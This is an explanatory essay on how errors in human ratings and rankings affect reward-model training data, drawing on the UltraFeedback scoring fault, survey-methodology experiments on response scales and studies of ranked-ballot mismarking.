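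Accuracy on held-out data is also less useful for detecting systematic misreading. Wu kept the test labels clean, but developers usually test a reward model on labels from the same raters who supplied the training data. If those raters share a misunderstanding, a reward model that learns it will score well. Wu found that statistical tests could detect random reversals even at 10%, but the tests required several trained models or one known to be clean, and developers seldom have either. The 16% and 33% figures are hard to use as safety limits because they apply to random errors in one dataset, which by Wu's estimate already contained 10–15% noise before the experiment.

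### A scoring fault in UltraFeedback

Sometimes the rater's judgment is clear and the error occurs afterwards. UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4, stores a written critique and an overall score for each response, along with separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. In 2023, staff at Argilla, a data annotation company, sorted the dataset by score and noticed that many of the highest-scoring chosen responses were bad. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, the critiques of these responses were highly negative, but most of the stored scores were 10, the highest possible. Argilla reported the fault to the dataset's maintainers and narrowed it down to about 2,000 problematic examples.

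Zephyr-7B-beta, a popular open chatbot, had already been trained on the faulty scores. Its developers used the overall scores to build pairs of better and worse responses, then trained the chatbot on those pairs with direct preference optimization. This method doesn't use a separate reward model, so the chatbot learned directly from the errors. On 1 December 2023, Argilla released its own version, Notus. Argilla trained it the same way but chose the better response in each pair by the average of the four separate ratings.

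Wu cites this episode as a bug whose correction changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. The figure comes from Argilla, which reported a different chosen response in about 50% of cases, but it combines two changes. Argilla avoided the faulty scores and also began picking the winner by the average of four ratings, which would sometimes disagree with even a correctly recorded overall score. When it released Notus, Argilla described the choice between the overall score and the average as an open question, to be settled once the scores had been repaired. Averaging also treats the steps between ratings as equal and the four qualities as equally important, and the labels it produces still contain the trade-off between helpfulness and safety that *Helpful or Safe?* describes.

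The effect on the finished chatbots was small. On AlpacaEval, which compares a chatbot's answers with a reference model's, Notus scored 91.4% and Zephyr 90.6%. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of 10, Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr 7.34. Many of the replaced responses may have been nearly as good as the new ones, or the benchmarks may be too coarse to show the difference. Argilla's staff found the fault by reading the critiques next to the scores, which was possible only because the dataset kept both.

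## Survey experiments on how people read response scales

The threshold model describes where a rater's cutoffs lie, but it doesn't explain why they lie there. Survey researchers have studied this for decades, mostly with split-ballot experiments, which give different versions of a question to randomly chosen parts of a sample. Because assignment is random, a large difference in the answers must come from the question. *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) describes the standard four-step account of how people answer survey questions. A respondent works out what the question means, searches memory, combines what they find into a judgment, and matches that judgment to one of the options. A mismatch can begin at the first step, when people misunderstand the question, or at the last, when they have a clear judgment but use the scale in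 a way the researcher didn't expect.

### The same labels with different numbers

In July 1988, interviewers from the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organization, asked 1,032 West German adults how successful they had been in life. Each person saw a ladder with eleven steps, from "not at all successful" at the bottom to "extremely successful" at the top. The steps were numbered from 0 to 10 for some people and from −5 to 5 for the others. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991) report in *Rating Scales* that 34% of people who saw the 0 to 10 ladder chose a step between 0 and 5, but only 13% of those who saw the −5 to 5 ladder chose one of the matching steps, −5 to 0. With both ladders coded from 0 to 10, the average was 6.4 for the first group and 7.3 for the second.

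The two groups should have felt about equally successful, so the threshold model can convert their answers into an estimate of how far each threshold moved. The last column of the table gives these estimates in standard deviations of private judgment. They assume that private judgments follow a normal curve, and they leave out the few undecided people.

| Step | At or below it, 0 to 10 ladder | At or below it, −5 to 5 ladder | Downward shift of the threshold above it |
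|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or −1 | 14% | 4% | 0.7 |
| 5 or 0 | 34% | 13% | 0.7 |
| 6 or 1 | 48% | 22% | 0.7 |
| 7 or 2 | 68% | 45% | 0.6 |
| 8 or 3 | 88% | 80% | 0.4 |
| 9 or 4 | 94% | 94% | 0.1 |

The negative numbers made people more generous, but unevenly across the scale. They moved the lower and middle thresholds a long way and the highest one hardly at all, which changed the spacing of the categories. A developer who pooled ratings from the two ladders therefore couldn't correct for the difference by subtracting a constant.

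Schwarz and colleagues think that respondents use the numbers to work out what the labels mean. "Not at all successful" could mean having no particular successes, which a 0 beside the label suggests, or having failed, which a −5 suggests. Someone whose life has gone all right, with no great successes or failures, therefore belongs near the bottom of the scale that starts at 0 but near the middle of the one that starts at −5.

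A simpler explanation is that people dislike giving themselves a negative score. To test this, the researchers gave 101 German students an anonymous questionnaire. Half rated their own success and childhood happiness, and half rated their parents'. The average rating of their own success was 5.96 on the 0 to 10 ladder and 7.38 on the other, while the averages for their parents' success were 7.04 and 8.13. If vanity were the cause, the effect should have been smaller for parents. It was not reliably smaller, though people may also want to protect their parents' reputation.

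The third experiment avoided that problem by asking 22 students to interpret a stranger's answers. When the stranger had rated satisfaction with his health at −4 on the −5 to 5 scale, the students guessed that he had seen a doctor 2.2 times in the past month. When he had chosen the equivalent step on the 0 to 10 scale, a 1, they guessed 1.0. The sample is tiny, and interpreting someone else's rating is a different task from choosing one's own, but the result fits the idea that the numbers change the meaning of the labels. *The numeric values of rating scales* later reported the main effect in a mail and telephone survey of 412 adults.

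Schwarz and colleagues advise researchers to use negative numbers when the two ends of a scale are opposites, and to start from zero when the scale measures how much there is of one thing. By that rule, a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better" should run from negative to positive numbers, while a scale for the helpfulness of a single response should start from zero. If the helpfulness scale included negative numbers, raters might keep them for answers that do harm. Recoding the ratings afterwards can't affect how raters read the labels, because they see only the original numbers.

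### How even the steps are

The same data suggest that the steps differ in size. If private judgments are normally distributed, step 3 on the −5 to 5 ladder covers about 1.0 standard deviation of private judgment and step 1 covers about 0.36. A squared-error loss would treat the two steps as equal, even though one is almost three times as wide as the other. Assuming a different distribution would give different widths.

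A report by the US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology describes a more direct comparison. In the pilot for a national survey on the seriousness of crimes, people read short descriptions of offenses and scored each against a bicycle theft, which had a score of 10. Interviewers alternated between two sets of instructions. One let people give any number, so a crime twenty times as serious would get 200. The other asked for a number between 0 and 1,000. With the capped scale, answers clustered at 1,000. This compressed the scores of the crimes that people thought extremely serious and made the scores of milder ones too high by comparison. The designers chose the open-ended method, although it was slightly harder to explain and its statistical advantage was marginal. Few people went above 1,000 even when they could.

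One way to reduce crowding at the top of a scale is to add categories. The same report covers a test of 7-point and 10-point scales for questions about wellbeing. Answers were more spread out on the 10-point scale, and fewer people chose one of the top two categories, partly because two categories make up 29% of a 7-point scale but only 20% of a 10-point one. Answers on the two scales were about equally correlated with people's actual incomes, so the extra spread may have been mostly noise, but some of the more detailed analyses favoured the 10-point scale.

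### Questions that people misunderstand

*The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews research from the 1960s by Belson and Speak on questions about television. One question asked what proportion of their evening viewing time people spent on news programmes. Very few of the 246 respondents knew what "proportion" meant, and only one knew how to work it out. Another asked whether people usually watched the advertisements between programmes on a weekday evening. Many took "weekday" to mean any day of the week, or any day except Sunday. Almost everyone who answered misinterpreted these two questions, yet their answers looked normal.

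*Methods for Testing and Evaluating Survey Questions* (Presser, Couper and colleagues, 2004) describes a version of Belson's method from the mid-1960s in which six interviewers, after two weeks of training, revisited people in London the day after an ordinary interview. They repeated the question and the person's answer, asked what the person had thought the question meant, and had them work out the answer again aloud. Four analysts then listened to 265 recorded interviews and counted the problems. The method's weak point is that people had to reconstruct their thoughts from the day before, which later research suggests they do badly. The questions covered only a few topics, so it is hard to estimate a general rate of misunderstanding from the results, but they show that almost everyone can misunderstand a question that looks easy.

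Supplying a definition doesn't reliably help. In a check on the 1966 Sample Census of England and Wales, one householder in six had reported the wrong number of rooms. The researchers blamed this mainly on people who already knew how many rooms they had by their own definition and ignored the official one. The same problem applies to "helpful", since every annotator already has their own idea of what it means. *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys* notes that respondents who can click for a definition often don't realize they need one. Interviewers can do better by discussing the question until the respondent understands it as intended. *Clarifying question meaning in a household telephone survey* reports a national survey in which this seemed to improve comprehension but lengthened the interviews. The researchers concluded that pretesting and rewording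 alone would not easily remove the misunderstandings.

One reason is that testers disagree about what is wrong with a questionnaire. Presser and colleagues describe an experiment in which three organizations each held ten trial interviews to learn how people understood the same questionnaire. The specific problems they found overlapped only modestly. An ordinary rehearsal of the survey is even less likely to reveal a misreading, because a person who misunderstands a multiple-choice question usually gives no sign of it.

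### Agreement, middle options and layout

People may also understand a statement and still mark the wrong side. Kalton and Schuman report an experiment in which Schuman and Presser asked people to agree or disagree that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. Other people got the same statement with "individuals" and "social conditions" swapped. 59.6% agreed with the first version, but only 43.2% disagreed with the second. These shares would have been equal if everyone had answered according to content. If the same people had answered both versions, with nobody undecided, at least 16% would have agreed with two opposite statements.

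Questionnaire designers often reverse some items to catch acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. But reversal causes other errors when people miss the word "not" or assume that a high number is always good. In a 1985 simulation, Schmitt and Stults found that if only about 10% of respondents ignored the reversal, a standard analysis would make the reversed items appear to measure a separate trait. An annotation form that asks for helpfulness, where 5 is good, and then harmfulness, where 5 is bad, could lead raters to make the same mistake.

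Offering a middle option changes many answers. In experiments by Kalton and colleagues, it raised the share of neutral answers by 15 to 49 percentage points, and Presser and Schuman found increases of 10 to 20 points. In Presser and Schuman's studies, the new neutral answers came proportionally from both sides, so the balance of opinion stayed the same. In that case, a developer who added an "equal" button and deleted the ties would get the same Bradley–Terry gap as before, though from fewer comparisons. But in two of Kalton and colleagues' three experiments with three-point scales, the balance shifted, which would have changed the gap.

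On-screen layout also affects how people read a scale. In web experiments published in 2004, Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad found that people treat the visual middle of a list as the middle of the scale. When "don't know" and "no opinion" appeared as extra buttons at the end of the same column, the visual middle moved down the list and people's answers shifted in the same direction. A dividing line between the scale and the extra buttons reduced the problem. The order of the options has a weaker effect, and Kalton and Schuman describe only a slight tendency to favour the first option on a written list.

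The way a question is asked can change people's answers even when it is about a fact. In a telephone experiment by Locander and Burton, interviewers asked whether a family's income was more than a certain amount, then repeated the question with other amounts. When they started at $5,000 and worked up, 37.5% of respondents reported an income of at least $15,000, compared with 63.7% when they started at $25,000 and worked down.

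### Response styles across people and countries

Some differences in ratings come more from the rater than from the question. One person might rate three responses 1, 4 and 7, while another rates the same responses 3, 4 and 5. They agree on the order and on the middle response, but a reward model trained with squared error would learn gaps three times as large from the first rater. Subtracting each rater's average corrects for harsh and generous raters, but it would do nothing here because both average 4. Dividing by each rater's spread would help, provided that both had seen responses of similar quality.

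How people use response scales varies between countries. Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995) compared more than 5,000 high-school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States on 57 seven-point questions. The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than the North Americans, and the US students chose the extremes most often. These differences were fairly small and did not change the conclusions drawn from comparing the countries' average answers.

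A gap like this is hard to interpret because countries differ in language, customs and structure all at once, as Smith (2002) points out in *Constructing Cross-National Surveys*. Students who choose the midpoint may be cautious about using the scale, hold moderate opinions, or be reading a translation in which the end label sounds stronger. Developers whose annotators work in several countries face the greatest risk when each group rates different material. If one country's annotators rate most of the medical answers and avoid the ends of the scale, the reward model will learn that medical answers differ little in quality. Degrees of preference carry the same risk, because some people also avoid extreme categories such as "much better".

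### Rating thirteen qualities or ranking them

In 1980 the General Social Survey, which regularly interviews a national sample of American adults, included an experiment on what people value in children. It listed 13 qualities, such as honesty, obedience, good judgment and curiosity. A random third of the 1,468 respondents rated the importance of each on a five-point scale. The others picked the three most important qualities, then the most important of those three, and did the same for the least important.

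Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, used the experiment to compare ratings with rankings. A working-paper version, *The Measurement of Values for Children*, gives results for the 973 parents in the sample. The average ratings and average rankings put the qualities in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.966, and honesty came first in both. Either format would therefore have been enough to find out what parents value on average.

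The two formats produced very different results for individual parents, however. In the rankings, parents who favoured self-direction (judgment, responsibility, curiosity) tended to place conformity (obedience, manners, neatness) low. In the ratings, the two sets of values were positively correlated, at 0.678, because some people rated everything high. Parents' education, income, occupation, race and religion explained 44% of the variation in self-direction versus conformity in the rankings and 27% in the ratings.

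*Satisficing* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) proposed that some people had satisficed, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for an acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. Of the 468 people who rated the qualities, 9.8% gave all 13 the same rating, and another 10.9% gave the same rating to all but one or two. Less educated respondents varied their ratings less, although the correlation was only 0.25. Parents, who have more reason to think about the subject, did no better than people without children, which the theory had not predicted.

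Krosnick and Alwin then removed these people in stages. They estimated the correlation between self-direction and conformity using a statistical model that already allowed for a general tendency to give high ratings. The correlation was −0.12 in the full sample and −0.47 after they removed everyone who gave the same rating to eight or more qualities, which was much closer to the result from rankings. In *A Test of the Form-Resistant Correlation Hypothesis*, their 1988 article on these data, they concluded that ranking may be the better way to measure values.

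That conclusion is less secure than it looks. Removing the people who rated everything the same, who are the clearest satisficers, moved the correlation only from −0.121 to −0.123. Nearly all of the change came from removing people who had made some distinctions, and by the last stage more than two-fifths of the sample had been removed. Someone who thinks honesty, manners and good judgment are all extremely important gives the same ratings as someone who made no effort to distinguish them. Dropping both leaves a sample of people who see sharper contrasts, and the analysis then finds sharper contrasts. Krosnick and Alwin found that the spread of the underlying values stayed about the same as the sample shrank, which answers part of this objection.

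A ranking also creates contrasts of its own. Every ranking of $K$ items uses the same set of positions, so each person's scores add up to the same total. A total that never varies has a variance of zero, and this forces the items to be negatively correlated on average. If all the items vary equally, then

$$\text{average correlation} = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

When people rank 13 qualities at random, the expected correlation between the ranks of any two is −0.08, which is too small to explain much of the opposition between self-direction and conformity. For three chatbot responses it is −0.5, so even people who ranked them at random would seem to think that what is good about one is bad about another. Survey researchers can estimate how many people rank at random by adding an anchor question. A rater who finds two responses equally good also has to invent an order.

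Other researchers favor ratings. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, argued that ratings are the more valid measure, and an earlier study cited in *The Measurement of Values for Children* found that ratings predicted other answers slightly better. Ranking also takes about three times as long as rating, by one estimate. Which format is better probably depends on whether people actually face a trade-off between the items. For example, parents can want a child to be both honest and polite, whereas a chatbot can send only one of its candidate responses.

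### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

A more careful rater or a better form could reduce laziness and forced contrasts, but preference reversals are harder to remove. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles worth nearly the same on average. In a typical pair, one gamble gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, averaging $3.95. The other gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, averaging $3.94.

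People first chose which gamble in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the gambles one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Many chose the safe gamble and then put a higher price on the risky one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people priced the risky gamble higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe one. The opposite reversal was rare. Careless answers would produce both kinds, so random error can't be the explanation. Two economists, Grether and Plott, suspected that people weren't trying hard enough, so they repeated the experiment in 1979 with real money at stake, but the reversals persisted.

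Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that the two tasks lead people to start from different features of a gamble. People naming a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds, while people choosing between gambles pay more attention to the chance of winning. Neither answer is a mistake, and a person may not have a single value for the gamble that both tasks measure.

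If reversals also happen with text, no single reward score could fit both ratings and comparisons, however many of each the developer collected. The effect may well differ in size for text, because a rating from 1 to 7 doesn't correspond to anything obvious in a paragraph of advice the way a price in dollars corresponds to the prize.

### Unstable answers and missing opinions

People will also answer when they have no opinion. Kalton and Schuman describe two questions about proposed laws so obscure that almost nobody could have heard of them. About 30% of respondents gave an opinion anyway. When the question included an explicit "no opinion" option, that share fell to 10% or less. For more ordinary topics, asking people first whether they had an opinion typically raised the share who said they had none by 20 to 25 percentage points.

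The political scientist Philip Converse called these empty answers non-attitudes. In a 1964 essay he analysed interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people's answers changed from one interview to the next, but the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers about as well as they predicted the 1958 ones. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the prediction would have been weaker for 1960. Converse proposed that some people had firm, unchanging opinions and the rest answered more or less at random. This model fitted almost perfectly for a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business.

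In 1975 Christopher Achen, also a political scientist, argued that the questions were largely to blame. Perhaps nearly everyone has a stable opinion, but the wording is so vague that anyone may choose an answer that doesn't match their opinion on a given day. The two accounts are surprisingly hard to tell apart. Suppose opinion is evenly divided on a yes-or-no question. In Converse's account, 36% of people always give the same answer and 64% toss a coin each time. In Achen's, everyone has a fixed opinion and a 20% chance of giving the wrong answer each time.

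| | Firm opinions and coin tosses | Fixed opinions and a 20% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between any two interviews | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Same answer in three interviews | 52% | 52% |
| Same answer in four interviews | 44% | 41% |
| Two of each answer in four interviews | 24% | 15% |

With three interviews, Converse's and Achen's models predict the same share of people for every sequence of answers. Both also fit Converse's best evidence, that people who switched sides between the first two interviews were unpredictable in the third. In Achen's model, a person who switched must have answered wrongly once, and either answer is equally likely to be the mistake. A fourth interview would help distinguish the models, because people who answer at random split two and two more often than people who hold a stable opinion and sometimes answer wrongly.

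If some people have no opinion, researchers should give them a way to say so, but if the question is vague, they should rewrite it or average several questions on the same subject. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter are closer to a third position, which Zaller and Feldman developed in 1992, that people often form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind. On this view, someone with many relevant beliefs might still give different answers on different days.

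Krosnick's theory of satisficing, which he set out in full in 1991, complicates the first remedy, offering a "no opinion" option. He argued that people take more shortcuts when a question is difficult, when they find such thinking hard, and when they have little motivation. Choosing "no opinion" is also a shortcut, so some people who choose it could have formed an opinion with a little effort. In a case Krosnick and Alwin describe, Americans who thought that Russian leaders wanted to get along with the United States were much more likely to think that Arab nations wanted peace with Israel, but the relationship vanished when the survey offered a "no opinion" option. Either the option had removed empty answers that created a false pattern, or it had given people with real opinions an easy way out, and we can't tell which from the data.

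### From survey respondents to paid annotators

Annotators judge text in front of them, so they need to remember much less than someone answering questions about housing policy or last year's visits to the doctor. That should make non-attitudes less common. In one experiment that Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe, half of the annotators had a "don't know" option, and fewer than 3% chose it, far below the 20 to 25 percentage points that such options draw in opinion surveys. This may be because annotators nearly always have a view, or because paid workers worry about looking unhelpful.

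Misunderstanding the question is more likely to carry over from surveys to annotation. Survey respondents often skip instructions and seldom open a linked definition, especially when they think they already know the word. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter note that OpenAI's annotation screen for InstructGPT put extra information for three of its questions behind links or pop-up text. They suspected that putting definitions in the question itself, as survey designers advise, would improve labels, but knew of no research that had tested this. Layout effects carry over at least in part, since annotators who saw the same tweets in different screen layouts flagged different shares of them as offensive.

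Annotators can receive training, which survey respondents almost never get. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a 2026 course by Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, recommends making annotators pass a test on examples with known answers, letting them report unclear instructions early, and monitoring agreement as they work. According to the course, however, the common practice is to give them a PDF without feedback or a chance to ask questions, start production immediately, and check quality afterwards. The recommended training should bring raters' thresholds closer together, but it can also teach everyone the same misreading, which would raise agreement and make the misreading harder to detect.

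A survey respondent answers a set number of different questions, while an annotator may answer the same question hundreds of times. Annotators could develop steadier thresholds with practice or become careless from boredom. In one study, annotators were less likely to flag hate speech or offensive language in tweets they saw later, but the design couldn't show whether they had become tired, more skilled or used to such content. Judgments still drift when each annotator sees the items in a different random order, but the drift no longer favours particular items.

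Workers paid by the task earn more by working faster, an incentive that most surveys lack, and Eckman and colleagues say that many crowdworkers earn less than the minimum wage. Even among unhurried survey respondents, some start answering "no" once they learn that "yes" leads to follow-up questions. An annotation form that demands a written explanation for "much better" but not for "slightly better" would give workers a similar reason to choose the milder option, and a loss function with a margin would treat their ratings as smaller differences in quality.

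Annotators usually see the alternative responses side by side. This helps them distinguish between responses, because they are less likely to give both a 4 out of habit. But it also makes each rating depend on the other responses shown. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter compare this contrast effect to standing next to a very tall person, who makes everyone else look short. An adequate answer may get a 6 beside a terrible one and a 4 beside an excellent one. Researchers can correct for this later only if the dataset records which responses appeared together.

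## What ballots show about marking and counting rankings

Mistakes can be easier to detect on ranked ballots than in surveys, where an answer to a misread question usually looks like any other. Election officials keep the marks, some places publish them ballot by ballot, and the rules for turning marks into votes are public. Some errors are visible on the ballot, such as two candidates marked as first choice. But if a voter makes a valid mark for the wrong candidate, nobody can detect the mistake by looking at the ballot.

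### Valid votes for the wrong candidate

The best-known case comes from the 2000 US presidential election, which didn't use rankings. The ballot in Palm Beach County, Florida, listed the candidates in two columns, with a single column of punch holes between them. George W. Bush and Al Gore were first and second on the left, and Pat Buchanan of the small Reform Party was first on the right. The holes alternated between the two sides, so the second hole was Buchanan's and the third was Gore's. A Gore supporter who read only the left column would punch the second hole and vote for Buchanan. Bush's supporters ran less risk because his name and his hole both came first.

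*The Butterfly Did It* (Wand, Shotts and colleagues, 2001) estimated how many of Buchanan's votes were mistakes. The county used this "butterfly" layout only for the presidential race and only on election day, while absentee voters got a different ballot. Buchanan received 0.22% of the absentee votes but 0.85% of the 387,356 election-day votes. At the absentee rate, he would have received 854 election-day votes, but he received 3,310, a difference of 2,456.

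No other Florida county had a significant gap between the two kinds of ballot, which suggests that the gap came from confusion rather than from absentee voters liking Buchanan less. The voters' other choices also suggest confusion. Of those who voted for the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, 10.2 in 1,000 chose Buchanan on the butterfly ballot, compared with 1.7 in 1,000 on the absentee ballot. Across all the Democrat's election-day votes, that difference amounts to about 2,300 mistakes. Since 89.6% of his absentee supporters voted for Gore, Wand and colleagues concluded that at least 2,000 of the mistaken votes were meant for Gore, who lost Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

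The 2,456 votes are only 0.6% of the county's election-day total, but 74% of Buchanan's. Most of the marks for one option can therefore be wrong even when the overall error rate is low. The errors also ran mostly in one direction, so a larger electorate would not have cancelled them out. A recount could not have found them either, because inspectors can tell which hole a voter punched but not which candidate the voter meant to choose.

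Researchers can count such errors directly if they know beforehand whom people intend to vote for. In *The Impact of Ballot Type on Voter Errors*, Herrnson and Hanmer compared people's stated intentions with the votes they cast and found that votes for the wrong candidate substantially outnumbered accidental blanks.

### One skipped rank under two counting rules

Most ranked elections in the United States use instant-runoff voting. Officials count the first choices, and if nobody has a majority they eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes and move those ballots to their next choice. They repeat this until someone wins. The ballot is usually a grid with a row for each candidate and a column for each rank. Voters can mismark it by giving two or more candidates the same rank (an *overvote*), leaving a column blank and using a later one (a *skipped rank*), or giving one candidate more than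 one rank (a *repeated candidate*, or over-ranking).

Voters in the United States can leave the last few ranks blank without making an error. In most Australian contests, the same ballot would not count because voters must rank every candidate, as Maloy and Ward (2021) point out in *The Impact of Input Rules and Ballot Options on Voting Error*.

Skipped ranks are harder to interpret. In *Deficiencies in Recent Research on Ranked Choice Voting Ballot Error Rates*, Parry and Kidd describe a five-candidate ballot on which the voter ranks B first, D second and A fifth. The voter may mean that A is their third choice but far behind B and D, or that A is the worst of the five and they can't decide between C and E.

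Suppose 20 people fill in their ballots this way and the final round is between A and C. Among everyone else, A has 480 votes and C has 490.

| Counting rule | What the 20 ballots add | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass over the blanks and treat A as the third choice | 20 votes for A | A wins, 500 to 490 |
| Stop counting at the first blank | Nothing | C wins, 490 to 480 |

If all 20 voters think A is the worst candidate, they prefer C, and C should win by 510 to 480. The first rule instead gives their votes to A, who wins. If A is their third choice, the second rule discards 20 votes that would have elected A. Parry and Kidd favour the first rule, and most places count such ballots. They concede that nobody can determine the voter's intention from the marks, but argue that officials shouldn't try to guess it.

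A ranking of five chatbot responses with the same gap would be just as ambiguous. If a developer split it into ten pairs, seven would come out the same on either reading, and the pair of C and E would stay undecided. The order of the other two pairs, A against C and A against E, would depend on the reading.

Overvotes raise a similar problem. Under Colorado's rule, which Boulder County's *Determination of Voter Intent* (2023) reproduces, an overvote invalidates that rank and every lower one, so a ballot that ranks X and Y first and Z second counts for no one. Minnesota's ranked-choice cities would count it for Z, although the voter placed Z below both X and Y. An instant runoff has no good way to use this ballot, but a pairwise loss does, because the marks clearly imply that the voter prefers both X and Y to Z. Helgaas (2025), in *The Instant Runoff Voting Patchwork*, notes that these differences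 between jurisdictions change how many ballots officials disqualify, and proposes common rules.

### How many ranked ballots contain an error

Stephen Pettigrew and Dylan Radley conducted the largest count, analysing about 3 million ballot records from New York City, San Francisco, Alaska and Maine. They circulated their results in 2023 and published them in *Political Behavior* in 2025. According to the abstract in Ballotpedia's *Academic studies on ranked-choice voting (RCV)*, 4.8% of voters in a typical ranked race mismarked their ballots in at least one way. Most of those votes still counted. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Study* reports that officials rejected 0.35% of ballots in the first round of counting and 0.53% by the final round.

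Parry and Kidd give Pettigrew and Radley's figures for each kind of error. The categories overlap slightly because some voters made more than one.

| Error | Share of all ballots | Share of those ballots rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated candidate | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Skipped rank | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Overvote | 0.6% | 65.8% |

The dispute is mainly about how ranked races compare with ordinary ones, in which voters mark one candidate. Pettigrew and Radley found that officials were about ten times as likely to reject a vote for an improper mark in a ranked race as in an ordinary one. Parry and Kidd, a mathematician and a statistician at Utah Valley University, call the comparison a false equivalence. They are sympathetic to ranked voting and want any extra errors weighed against its benefits. They say it lets an average of 17% more votes affect the contest between the top two candidates.

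They object that skipped ranks and repeated candidates have no counterpart on a single-choice ballot and rarely prevent anyone from counting the vote. For that reason, the 4.8% shouldn't be compared with an error rate from ordinary races. The objection doesn't undermine the comparison of rejected votes, which leaves out the harmless errors. They also argue that "ten times" makes a small difference sound large, since the rejection rate in ordinary races was 0.04%. Both descriptions are accurate. Ranked races lost about half a percentage point more votes, which is too few to affect most elections but could matter in a close one.

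Parry and Kidd also object that the comparison mixes different elections and compares a new method with one that voters have used all their lives. Pettigrew and Radley partly avoided this by using ranked and ordinary races on the same ballot, as they explain in *Ranked choice ballots give voters more options*, reposted by NBC News Clone. The same people therefore voted in both kinds of race on the same day, although the races could still differ in how many candidates ran and how much voters cared about them.

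The statistics depend on what counts as an error, which is disputed. According to Parry and Kidd, the two researchers treat skipped ranks as a sign of misunderstanding but see most repeated candidates as political expression. Parry and Kidd find this inconsistent, since neither skipping a rank nor repeating a candidate gives the voter any advantage. They consider an error meaningful only if it makes the ballot impossible to process.

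That may be a sensible test for an election official, but a researcher who wants to know what people meant needs a different one, because officials can process the ballot with A in fifth place and still give A a vote that the voter would have given to C. Neither percentage estimates how often officials misread voters. The 0.53% is how often votes dropped out of the count, and the 4.8% is how often marks broke the instructions, which includes some deliberate choices and excludes every valid mark for the wrong candidate.

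Blank ranks are also hard to interpret. When Maine first used ranked voting in a statewide election, in June 2018, many voters did not rank all the candidates. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nearly 9000 Ballots Were Not Counted in Maine's New Election System* (2018) reports that it was unclear whether these voters were confused, exhausted or content to leave some ranks blank.

### Comparing ballot formats directly

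Before-and-after comparisons don't show whether ranking itself causes the errors. Scotland introduced ranked ballots for its local council elections in 2007, and Maloy and Ward report that the share of rejected votes rose from 0.8% to 1.8%. But Scotland also replaced single-member districts with multi-member ones, so voters faced two changes at once. In Minneapolis, the rate of uncounted votes stayed about the same after the switch to ranked ballots. In Maine's two congressional districts, it fell from about 3.5% in 2016 to just over 2% in 2018, but these figures include blank votes, and some people in 2016 probably voted for president and left the rest of the ballot empty.

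Maloy and Ward therefore ran an experiment in the ten days before the "Super Tuesday" primaries of March 2020. They recruited more than 6,000 adults online in Colorado, Tennessee, Texas and Virginia, and asked them to vote in a mock presidential election with real candidates. They randomly assigned each person to mark a single candidate, rank the candidates, or grade them from A to F, and varied whether the list had six or eight names. The software let people mark the ballot however they liked, as a paper ballot would.

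In the mock election, the ranked and graded ballots, which asked people for more information, contained more violations of the instructions than the single-mark ballots. In the paper's regression, the odds of at least one violation were about 2.4 times as high with ranking and 1.4 times as high with grading. But neither format produced more void ballots, from which officials could count nothing.

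Some of the extra mistakes probably came from the form. With eight candidates, the share of mismarked ballots was 11 percentage points higher for ranking than for single marks. The survey software offered only six ranks, and Maloy and Ward suspect that some people put several disliked candidates in sixth place. The instructions also limited each candidate to one rank, but did not explicitly limit each rank to one candidate. A person who put two candidates in sixth place may have expressed their opinion accurately, even though the form did not allow ties.

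The definition of a void ballot also varied with the format. A ranked ballot was void if two candidates shared the highest rank, but a graded ballot was void if every candidate got the same grade, even though the instructions didn't forbid this. Maloy and Ward left out blank ballots and did not try to identify valid votes that went to the wrong candidate. Their experiment can't show which format best captured what people wanted.

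The advocacy group FairVote publicized the experiment as evidence for ranked voting. In the group's article *Ranked Choice Voting Reduces Ballot Errors and Inequities, New Study Shows*, Bartola wrote that ranking produced fewer void ballots than single marks, but the overall difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Bartola also wrote that participants received no instructions, but the paper on the experiment includes the instructions for all three formats.

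### Whether practice reduces errors

*More Choices, More Problems* (Cormack, 2023) compared New York City's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary, part of the city's first citywide round of ranked primaries, with two earlier elections in which voters marked one candidate. The average share of voided ballots across the city's 65 state assembly districts was 1.2% in 2021, down from 1.8% in 2017 and 1.4% in 2013, although Cormack had expected an increase.

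These averages are not quite comparable. The 2021 figure covers only overvotes, while the earlier ones include votes that went unrecorded because of any error. The 2021 records also leave out anyone who cast no valid vote in any of the ranked races, which would remove some of the most confused voters. So it is hard to tell whether ranking reduced voided ballots or Cormack counted them more narrowly.

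In 2021, districts with more college graduates tended to have fewer voided ballots, with a correlation of −0.73. The correlation was 0.18 in 2017 and also weak in 2013. Cormack estimated that a district at the 25th percentile for education would lose 1.5% of its ballots and one at the 75th percentile 0.9%. Parry and Kidd reply that the earlier elections were poor controls because popular candidates won them with over 70% of the vote, while more than a dozen people competed in 2021. A long list of candidates could have confused voters even without ranking.

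District averages also can't show which individuals made the mistakes. Maloy and Ward recorded each person's education in their experiment and found that it did not reliably predict errors on single-mark or ranked ballots. But the participants were online volunteers, who may have been more comfortable with forms than the average voter.

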